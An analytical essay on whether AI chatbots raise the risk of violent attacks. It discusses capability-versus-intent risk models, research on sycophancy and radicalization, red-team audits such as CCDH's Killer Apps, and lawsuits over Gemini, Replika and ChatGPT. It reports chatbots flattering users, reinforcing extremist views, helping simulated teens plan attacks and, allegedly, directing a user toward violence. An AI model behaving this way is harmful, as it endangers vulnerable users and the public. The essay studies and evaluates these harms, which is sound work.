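In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that the two rarely coincide. Someone who could release a plague today is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. The people who most want to kill strangers are usually not like that. Amodei acknowledges exceptions, including Ivins and Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor. He fears that AI could end this separation by giving an unstable loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

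An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 100,000 could build a weapon and 1,000 would want to use one. If ability and motive are unrelated, we would expect one person to have both. If capable people are only a tenth as likely to be willing, we would expect 0.1. If AI then gives a tenth of all adults the ability, regardless of motive, about 100 people would have both, which is a hundredfold increase in the first case and a thousandfold increase in the second.

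Righetti assumes the reverse, giving biologists ten times the intent rate of other STEM graduates. Both views are plausible, because training might make people think of committing an attack, while the resulting careers give them reasons not to.

The disagreement affects the proportional increase in risk more than the absolute increase. Righetti's model assumes that biologists' intent rate is ten times the graduates' rate. If it were a tenth of the graduates' rate instead, and AI changed only what people can do, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the model would rise from about 0.05 to 0.57 percent. That is more than a tenfold increase, compared with less than fivefold under Righetti's rates. But the added risk is similar, at about half a percentage point compared with a little over 0.6 points with Righetti's rates, because most of it comes from people without biology doctorates in both cases.

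The two views differ on how reassuring the small number of past attacks by experts should be. If capable people are the most likely to try, that number suggests that few people in any group are willing. If Amodei is right, experts have been an unusually peaceful group, and their record is weak evidence of what other people would do with the same skills.

Amodei's argument requires that people who already want to commit attacks can use the help AI gives them, but not that AI changes anyone's motives. Someone too disorganized to hold a job may also be too disorganized to follow months of instructions, however good they are. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that AI could help people with minimal expertise, but notes that they would still need access to laboratories and sensitive supplies, which is a barrier, although not an absolute one.

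### Letting the number of attempts change

Some models do allow AI to affect how many attacks people attempt. The cyber-risk model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 multiplies four terms:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of the four terms in this formula by 20 percent, expected damage would roughly double, because the terms are multiplied together and 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07. An evaluator who measured only the chance of success would report an increase of 20 percent.

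Murray and colleagues estimate the terms by asking experts how each would change if AI could reliably solve benchmark problems of a given difficulty. These benchmarks are standard sets of hacking problems for testing AI systems. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised total risk above a baseline with little or no AI use.

They also asked AI models to play the part of the experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. We don't know which group was closer to the truth. The disagreement suggests that estimates of how many people will attack depend heavily on who makes them, even in a field with far more incidents to learn from than bioterrorism.

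Kempkey and colleagues, in their August 2026 study of armed conflict and AI, make no numerical estimates of terrorism risk. They judge instead how likely each factor is to rise, using the scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which a "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 percent and "likely or probable" means 55 to 75 percent. They consider three ways in which capabilities might reach terrorists:

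| Pathway | Higher attempt rate | Higher success rate | Greater severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely, now and later | Likely now, highly likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later |
| AI-assisted coordination between groups | Realistic possibility later | Realistic possibility later | Realistic possibility later |

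They have moderate confidence in the first two rows and the least in the third, because AI has not yet let groups coordinate in ways they couldn't before. In all the judgments, they assume that terrorists will get access to sufficiently capable AI.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI offers people planning an attack the flexibility of a human mentor without another person knowing. A manual can't answer questions or adapt to a reader's circumstances. A mentor can do both, but might be an informant, and every conversation risks exposing the plot. Kempkey and colleagues still rate a near-term rise in attempts as only a realistic possibility, because motivation and organizational capacity limit who tries. They think a rise becomes likely once AI agents can carry out more of the steps themselves.

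They also point out that bomb-making instructions have been easy to find for decades without setting off a wave of sophisticated attacks, and they attribute this to the difficulty of carrying out the instructions. That may be right, but the lack of attacks could also be explained by very few readers wanting to bomb anyone. If execution was the obstacle, AI that helps with execution should lead to more attacks, but it would make much less difference if hardly anyone was interested.

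Both groups of researchers model a rise in the number of attackers mainly as a result of capability, because AI makes attacks feasible for more people or lets them attack more often. The benchmark scores that Murray and colleagues use would not measure whether a conversation changed what a person wanted, and Kempkey and colleagues do not include such a change among their three pathways.

### Reasons to start from capability

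OpenAI has a practical reason to focus on capability. One of its framework's five criteria for tracking a risk is that evaluators can measure capabilities that correlate closely with the potential for severe harm. A company can run these tests before it releases a model, repeat them on the next one and publish the results. Intent cannot be tested this way, and by the time incident records showed a change in intent, the model would probably have been replaced several times.

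There is also a mathematical reason. If AI doesn't change intent rates, their overall level cancels out when we divide the risk with AI by the risk without it. If all of Righetti's intent rates were ten times too low, the corrected chance of an epidemic would be about 1.7 percent without AI and 8 percent with it, but the ratio between them would not change. A company that wants to know whether a model multiplies the risk by two or by five can therefore set aside most of the uncertainty about how many people want to attack. It would still need to know how willingness differs between groups, as the comparison with Amodei's view shows.

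The company can't judge from that ratio alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since a 10% increase in a large risk may be less tolerable than a fivefold increase in a negligible one. The number of willing actors also no longer cancels out if AI changes intent, which it could do most obviously by making an attack look feasible. A large measured uplift is therefore also some evidence that more people will try, so it is least safe to treat demand as fixed when the measured uplift is largest.

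The difficulty of measuring intent is a better reason for leaving out the number of would-be attackers than for ignoring how a chatbot behaves. Evaluators can't count would-be attackers, but they can test a model with a simulated user who talks about killing people and see whether the model argues, goes along or encourages the user. The results would not show how many people intend to attack, but they would show whether one model was more likely than another to push such a person toward violence, which is roughly as much as a laboratory trial shows about the number of future attacks.

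Assuming a fixed number of willing actors can also make a model too pessimistic. If a chatbot talked some people out of violence or led them to seek help, the number of attempts might fall even as the remaining attackers became more capable. In Righetti's AI scenario, intent rates would have to fall by nearly four-fifths from their original levels to cancel out the rise in abilities. That is a lot to expect from conversation, but a smaller reduction would still offset part of the increase.

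The approach is weakest for attacks that need no special skill. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A person who drives a truck into a crowd needs no help from a chatbot, and will almost certainly kill fewer people than that threshold requires. If months of conversation with a chatbot had persuaded him to do it, tests for uplift in dangerous biology would not detect that.

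## Whether chatbots can radicalize people

The usual account of radicalization by chatbot has five steps. Someone tells a chatbot about a grievance, such as losing a job. The chatbot validates the grievance, then blames a group of people for it. Over the following weeks the user comes to trust the chatbot as a companion, and it replaces friends and relatives who would have objected. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) call this kind of private exchange a "closed loop" because no other person is there to interrupt it. They carried out the study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism.

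Researchers could not ethically try to lead volunteers through all five steps, so they have studied parts of the process without observing anyone become violent. Psychologists have measured how a chatbot's agreement affects ordinary people, usually in a single session. Extremism researchers have posed as radical users and graded the chatbots' replies.

### How much agreement changes people

Hundreds of millions of people use the main chatbots, and some turn to them for advice and emotional support. The chatbots tend to be agreeable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deception or something illegal.

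Agreement of this kind affects how people see their own quarrels. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to a less flattering one, and were less willing to repair the relationship. In the other, people read a scenario and a single AI reply, and the gap was about 62 percent. The effect may have been smaller in the live conversations because people already had firm views about their own conflicts.

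*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with an unmodified chatbot, some with one instructed to validate their views, and some with one instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

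Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the disagreeable ones did the opposite. The agreeable chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. People preferred these chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

In the third experiment, some chatbots argued with facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So a chatbot that only sympathizes might keep users coming back without changing their beliefs. It would probably also have to supply arguments to harden an opinion.

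In another experiment, from the 2026 paper *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Among the 105 people who used an unmodified chatbot, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third, a small effect of about 0.24 standard deviations. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly 60 percent of people grew more confident and 40 percent less. The unmodified chatbot behaved much like one that the researchers had told to supply confirming evidence.

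Small changes could in theory build on one another. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a mathematical model in which a user suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user becomes more confident and suggests a bolder version. Even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion this way, so the loop doesn't require a gullible or mentally ill person, at least in the model. Real users can also close the app, ask someone else or get bored, and the model can't be used to estimate how often they do.

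These results may not hold for every chatbot. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too agreeable, and Anthropic announced in December of that year that it had made Claude much less sycophantic, according to The New Republic. The experiments also concerned opinions that millions of people hold peacefully, such as views on gun control, and becoming slightly surer of one may not bring someone any closer to accepting violence.

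### Which chatbots supply an enemy

Dukić and colleagues tested the step in which a chatbot blames a group. Two analysts posed as users and talked with ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They played three kinds of user: someone curious about extremist ideas, a committed believer, and a believer who wanted to act. Each chatbot had 18 conversations of ten prompts each, for a total of 180 replies. The analysts scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), and counted scores of 4 and 5 as "higher-risk". A 4 meant the reply clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or hostility.

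| Chatbot | Type | Higher-risk replies out of 180 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 162 | 4.2 |
| Nomi | Companion | 22 | 2.2 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 14 | 1.9 |
| Replika | Companion | 6 | 2.2 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 5 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA (Meta AI) | General-purpose | 3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 2 | 1.4 |
| Grok | General-purpose | 2 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 0 | 1.4 |
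| Claude | General-purpose | 0 | 1.1 |

Arya is a chatbot owned by Gab, a social network that far-right extremists use. Arya's replies often included antisemitic or anti-immigrant conspiracy theories that the analysts had not mentioned, such as a claim that Jewish influence caused the rise of feminism. Such replies could lead a user who had only a vague complaint to blame a particular group for it.

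The nine mainstream chatbots gave 54 higher-risk replies out of 1,620, or one in 30. They more often accepted the user's framing without challenging it. Nomi did this in 49 percent of its replies and Replika in 42 percent, compared with less than 8 percent for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok.

The three companion chatbots produced 33 of the 54 higher-risk replies. This may be partly because the analysts had set them up as loyal, "edgy" friends who would not judge the user. An ordinary companion might give fewer such replies, although many real users presumably choose settings like the analysts'.

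Dukić and colleagues write that none of the chatbots encouraged violence and that even Arya argued strongly against it. But they labeled 26 of Arya's replies as "paramilitarism", which they define as encouraging people to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes one reply that urged the user to arm the household. It's hard to see how that fits the claim that no chatbot encouraged violence. The totals for milder categories are also uncertain. The study's text gives 48 replies from mainstream chatbots that actively encouraged or escalated extremist views, but the counts in its tables add up to 25.

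The average score of the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations it began by rejecting extremist claims and ended by adopting them. Dukić and colleagues suggest that early cautions lose their influence as a conversation grows, or that companies design chatbots to go along with users' preferences. Another possible explanation is that the later prompts were more difficult, because the analysts chose many of their own follow-up questions and pressed harder where they saw a weakness.

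Ten replies from one conversation are also weaker evidence than ten from separate conversations, because a chatbot that has started to go along with a user tends to continue. Nomi's 22 higher-risk replies could have come from as few as three conversations. This clustering hardly affects the result for Arya, which was extreme on every topic, but it makes the ranking of the mainstream chatbots less certain.

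Arya gave higher-risk replies 27 times as often as the mainstream chatbots did on average. The mainstream chatbots still produce more of these replies in total if they have more than 27 times as many conversations of this kind, which seems likely given their popularity. Their users are also more varied. Most people who use Arya probably chose it because they like Gab's politics, so it may reinforce existing beliefs more than it converts anyone.

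Extremists might also build chatbots to recruit people. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, warned of "terrorist chatbots" after talking to a fictional Islamic State commander on Character.ai. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) found little evidence that terrorists had built any, and pointed out that a user would first have to look for one.

*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (Windeler and Rice) describes a more systematic test, a benchmark that the nonprofit Christchurch Call Foundation is developing with Digital Public Square. An AI-simulated user vulnerable to radicalization holds a long conversation with the chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation against a set of criteria. The simulated users might glorify a past attack, build a case for extremism, or justify violence as a response to a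 grievance. People who work with former extremists check that the scenarios are realistic, and the developers compare the scores of AI judges with those of human experts.

Windeler and Rice promised results for later in 2026. The benchmark should make it easier to compare chatbots in long conversations, and expert checks should catch some of the problems of having two analysts improvise. But it will still measure what chatbots write to an imaginary person, so researchers need a different kind of study to learn what real people do after reading such replies.

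### Trust, and the people who might object

The fourth and fifth steps take longer than a laboratory session, and the evidence for them is thinner. There is some evidence that warmer chatbots agree with users more. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models trained to sound warmer made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated a false belief. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. A warm chatbot is therefore especially likely to make errors with a lonely, upset person who has a mistaken explanation for his troubles.

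*Technological folie à deux*, a theoretical paper on chatbots and mental health, suggests why such a user might not notice. People judge chatbots by the cues they use to judge one another, such as a confident tone, but chatbots write confidently whether or not they are right. Users also tend to underestimate a chatbot's sycophancy when it flatters them.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) comes closest to testing whether a chatbot displaces other people. Its five studies included 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations, and one followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. The studies compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, and the last two added a version that challenged users' views. The sycophantic chatbot gave immediate emotional support, and over time its users found human company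 more effortful and less satisfying.

In a longer trial, summarized in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. The assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may use chatbots more to begin with. The two trials don't contradict each other, because they varied different things. Together they suggest that a chatbot's style might matter, and that we shouldn't treat the loneliness of heavy users as proof of harm.

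People can also find friends tiring without losing the one friend who would have objected to an extremist idea. And chatbots that displaced friends would not always increase the risk of radicalization. The men in Marc Sageman's cases joined militant groups through friends and relatives. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* argues that companion chatbots could contribute to radicalization, but it also notes that even the Christchurch attacker of 2019, who acted alone, belonged to an online extremist culture of memes and manifestos. A chatbot that kept someone away from such company might lower the risk, though for now this is conjecture, as is the possibility that displacing friends would raise it.

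Small shifts in a user's views might accumulate over months. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that each conversation starts where the last one ended, so a user may not notice how far his views have moved. The three-week trial shows that researchers can run longer studies, but it measured how people felt about their relationships, and as far as we know, none of the participants were becoming more extreme.

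### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

One lawsuit alleges a more direct influence. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, first used Google's Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). He was estranged from his wife but had no documented history of mental-health problems. Within about two months he believed that Gemini was conscious, was his wife and needed a robotic body.

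*Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the lawsuit's central allegation, that in late September 2025 Gemini guided Gavalas on a mission to intercept a truck near Miami International Airport and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy all records and witnesses. He went there armed with knives, but no truck came. He killed himself a few days later. His father sued Google in March 2026.

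If the allegations are true, Gavalas's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that chatbots only help people who already want to do harm. He had no known wish to attack anybody before he began talking to Gemini. Capability-only models cover only people who already have that wish, so they would exclude him.

Google replied that the exchanges were fantasy role-playing, the Miami Herald reported. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The transcripts partly support this account. To Vima's *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, a Wall Street Journal report based on the transcripts, says that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in role-play and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the scenario resumed.

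The role-play argument may well matter in deciding whether Google is at fault, but it matters less in deciding whether Gavalas formed an intent, because he treated the story as real and drove to the airport. Gemini had given him real addresses, and the family's lawyer argues that finding an actual building there strengthened the delusion.

Google's argument would be stronger if Gavalas had written the violent parts of the story himself, but according to the lawsuit, Gemini devised the missions. Gavalas's father found about 2,000 pages of chat logs, which should show who first proposed hurting anyone. If Gemini did, the case is evidence that a chatbot can create violent intent, but if Gavalas did, Gemini encouraged a wish he already had.

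Even a complete transcript couldn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A man whose marriage was failing might have become delusional anyway and found his instructions somewhere else. Still, the instructions he found could have determined whether his delusion endangered strangers. He seems to have wanted a body for his "wife", with any deaths a means to that end. That intent might be easier to interrupt than a settled hatred of other people, because it would last only as long as he believed the story.

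The case doesn't follow the five steps in order. The companion came first, and then Gemini named enemies, including federal agents and Google's chief executive, and suggested that Gavalas could not trust his father. A delusion took the place of an ideology, so a study of political opinions would probably have missed it.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or told them they had some grand significance. This is a correlation, and the most absorbed users may also be the most likely to elicit such replies.

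The court may never decide whether Gemini created the intent, because the judge could accept Google's argument for dismissal without ruling on what happened to Gavalas. In its May 2026 request for dismissal, Google argued that the claims were really about the chatbot's output and raised difficult questions of free speech. It repeated in July that words and ideas from a general-purpose AI model can't be the basis for such a claim.

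### From a changed opinion to an attack

People made a similar argument about recommendation algorithms, which choose what a video site shows next. They argued that someone who watches a political video is offered a more extreme one and ends up in a "rabbit hole". Shin and Jitkajornwanich (2024) audited TikTok's algorithm and concluded that it promotes self-radicalization. But Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. They gave some of them heavily slanted recommendations and found little change in their views.

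The two results are compatible because researchers use audits to see what a system offers and experiments to see how it affects people. The study of Arya is an audit, and the history of recommendation algorithms is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot's alarming replies have alarming effects.

Chatbots could be more persuasive than a list of videos, since they write for one person and can answer each doubt as it comes up. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues found that a brief conversation changed attitudes. But experiments on both technologies can rule out only large, rapid effects on most people. They provide little evidence about slow effects or about effects on a few unusual people.

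A small average change in attitudes could greatly increase the number of people at risk. Suppose that support for violence follows a bell curve and that only people more than four standard deviations above the average are at risk of accepting mass violence. That would be about 32 people in a million. If a chatbot moved everyone a tenth of a standard deviation in that direction, the number would rise to about 48, an increase of half. An experiment with a few thousand participants would be unlikely to include anyone that extreme. The calculation assumes that people at the extreme move as much as everyone else, but they might be harder or easier to move.

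Even those 48 would only hold an opinion, and holding an opinion is separate from acting on it. Righetti estimated that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 extremists act violently in a given year. If chatbots brought 100,000 more people to an extreme belief, those rates would imply between one more violent person every six years and 17 every year, few of whom would attempt mass murder. The rates come from people radicalized in other ways. Someone whose only contact with a movement is a chatbot may be less committed than a recruit with comrades, or may be more isolated and desperate. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects conversations about extremism to what people do afterward.

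The number of known cases puts a rough upper limit on how often chatbots radicalize people. In December 2025 Allen could name only one confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalize himself toward political violence, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021 after weeks of talking to a Replika companion. Allen also mentioned a case before the French courts that might be similar. If chatbots led even one in a million of their hundreds of millions of users to attempt an attack each year, there would be hundreds of attackers, and investigators could hardly have missed them all.

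GNET's article objects that radicalization by chatbot happens in private. The objection is fair for people who change their opinions but don't act on them, but weaker for people who attack, because the police usually search their phones and computers afterward.

The limit is still too loose to be very reassuring. If chatbots led one user in 10 million to attempt an attack each year, that would be a few dozen people across many countries. Police would stop some of them early, and some of their chat logs would never become public. Yet the United States has had only about 0.08 mass shootings per million people a year, so an additional 0.1 per million would more than double the rate.

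## Whether chatbots encourage people already considering an attack

Most people who imagine attacking someone never decide to do it. Encouragement here means anything that moves a person from considering an attack to deciding on one. A chatbot might encourage someone by approving of the plan, weakening their doubts, treating the plan as an ordinary project, or failing to object when a friend would have been alarmed.

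Technical help differs from encouragement because it changes what someone can do. Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’: Chatbots helped researchers plot deadly attacks*. The replies may have helped him carry out the attack, but his requests don't show that they affected his decision.

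A cheerful, practical reply to someone who describes a plan can both teach them something and suggest that the plan isn't shocking. Validation alone did little to change political opinions in the experiments on sycophancy. But a person who has had a violent wish for months may need permission more than arguments, and nobody has tested that in an experiment.

### The "Killer Apps" test

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online harms, and CNN published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten popular chatbots. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Hart's *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* describes 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. The scenarios included school attacks,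 political assassinations, the killing of a healthcare executive, and politically or religiously motivated bombings.

Each conversation followed a script of four prompts. The first two suggested that the user had violence in mind, for instance by asking how to make bullies sorry and then about famous school shooters. The last two asked for help, such as with finding a location or a weapon. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports 720 replies in total, or 72 per chatbot, which fits 18 scenarios run twice each with two requests for help per run.

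Security Magazine's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* (2026) explains that the researchers scored each reply for assistance and discouragement. For assistance, they recorded whether the chatbot gave actionable information, tried to but failed, or refused. For discouragement, they checked whether the chatbot recognized the violent intent, warned of the consequences and urged the user to stop.

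Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies. Perplexity assisted in all of its replies, Meta AI in 97 percent and ChatGPT in 61 percent. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude, which refused 68 percent of requests, and Snapchat's My AI, which refused 54 percent. Each chatbot gave only 72 replies, so chance could shift these percentages by about 11 points, and My AI's true refusal rate might be below half.

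The discouragement scores are better evidence about encouragement, because failing to object is one form of it. Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of its replies, and CCDH judged that none of the other nine chatbots did so reliably. The average for all ten was 12 percent, so the other nine averaged about 5 percent.

A chatbot can refuse a request without discouraging the user from violence. My AI refused most requests but was still one of the nine chatbots that did not reliably discourage users. Claude discouraged more often than it refused, so in at least 8 percent of its replies it objected to violence without refusing the request. Security Magazine reports that some chatbots tried to talk the user out of an attack and supplied the information anyway. It is hard to guess how a would-be attacker would take such a reply.

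Only Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, actively encouraged violence. It did so in seven cases, and in six of them it also offered help. If each case was a single reply, the seven make up about a tenth of its scored replies. The researchers were talking to a character from a Japanese comic. One reply suggested that the user "use a gun" on the head of a health insurance company. Two of the other published examples recommended beating someone up, so not all seven cases encouraged killing. The character's style might make the suggestions easier to dismiss as fiction, though a 13-year-old might not do so.

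Meta said it had fixed the problem, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved its Copilot chatbot. Google said the researchers had tested an older model and that some of its replies had been appropriate. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and said conversations with its characters are fictional.

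The results may well be out of date, but newer models are not always safer. Kaun (2026), presenting CCDH's research, describes an earlier test with prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave harmful content in 53 percent of responses, compared with 43 percent for its predecessor.

Like other tests with simulated users, this one couldn't show whether an objection would have changed anyone's mind. Each request was also ambiguous on its own, because many people want a map of a school for harmless reasons. A chatbot had to connect the requests with the earlier prompts to detect the danger, and real attackers may not supply such prompts.

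The script also didn't include a user who was wavering. Encouragement would matter most to someone who wrote that he was having second thoughts, but a test of four fixed prompts can't show how a chatbot would answer him, or how replies would change after months of conversation.

### Chail, Florida State and Pirkkala

The clearest example of a chatbot approving of a plan is the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 when he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Prosecutors told the court that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. It replied that it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin, and it called his purpose of killing the Queen "very wise".

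But Chail had formed the intent before he began chatting with Sarai. He wanted revenge for the massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919, and earlier in 2021 he had applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the army to get close to the royal family. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 the judge sentenced him to nine years. Psychiatrists disagreed about his state of mind, but the judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic.

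This makes it unlikely that Replika gave Chail the idea, though it could still have encouraged him to act on it. He had taken steps to get close to the Queen without a chatbot's approval, so he may not have needed it. But applying for a job is far less drastic than climbing into a castle with a weapon, and Replika's approving replies came in the weeks between the two.

The evidence is more contested for the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people. A woman who sued OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

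Neither the allegation nor the defense establishes when the gunman first intended to attack. OpenAI's defense concerns what the company knew, but a chatbot could encourage a user without any employee reading the conversation. If the gunman never revealed his plan to ChatGPT, the chatbot could not have endorsed it, although it could still have reinforced a grievance behind the plan. A court would need the dated messages to distinguish these possibilities.

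A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. According to a GNET analysis described in Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, he had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. The Irish Examiner says only that he "allegedly" used one.

If GNET's account is right, the boy intended to attack for at least as long as he worked on the plan. GNET also sees features of other misogynist attacks in the case, which suggests that some of his ideas came from elsewhere. Refining a document sounds more like technical help than encouragement, but a person who goes over a plan for months with a chatbot that never objects may come to see the plan as normal. The most important fact about the case is therefore whether the chatbot ever objected, and the published accounts leave it out.

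### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Her attack injured at least 25 other people.

OpenAI had banned her account about eight months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI flagged the account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence, and that its staff debated telling the police but decided against it. An OpenAI vice president later said the activity had not shown "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

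After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. People still disagree about who decided not to alert them. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and its leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Other plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

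Much of what the public knows about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT comes from two articles by the journalist Mark Follman in Mother Jones in the fall of 2026, both of which rely on unnamed sources. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) repeats Follman's report that ChatGPT called a gun accessory she had made "super cute". Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026) also quotes a reply telling her she could "still be twisted". Follman describes technical help as well, but these two remarks are closer to encouragement because they treat an interest in violence as a charming part of her personality.

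Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that the attacker discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months and that it seems to have been her close confidant. The family of a badly wounded child similarly alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT acted as a counselor and ally, and that OpenAI had designed it to mirror and affirm users' emotions.

By late September, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits from people affected by the shooting. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that staff and students who were at the school had filed 30 of them that month, and that British Columbia's premier blamed those suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21. OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records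 are.

The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. The province is suing mainly over OpenAI's failure to call the police. A court could find that OpenAI should have called them without deciding whether its chatbot had made Van Rootselaar more likely to kill. It could also dismiss the suits on legal grounds even if the chatbot had encouraged her.

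OpenAI made its fullest defense in a motion to dismiss filed in the fall. The unredacted text became public on December 7, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI argues it does not have the duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

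Those are large numbers, but their meaning depends on how many such prompts she sent. ChatGPT refused nine in ten if she sent 2,000, but only about one in ten if she sent 20,000. One warm answer at a moment of doubt could also matter more than a hundred standard refusals. Still, the 500 suggestions to get help are evidence that the chatbot did not only flatter her.

The plaintiffs say that updates in the fall of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version after a run of safer responses and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. If so, ChatGPT may have had little influence on her final decision. But she had already talked with it for months, and if she did switch to another chatbot, another company may have the records of her last conversations before the attack.

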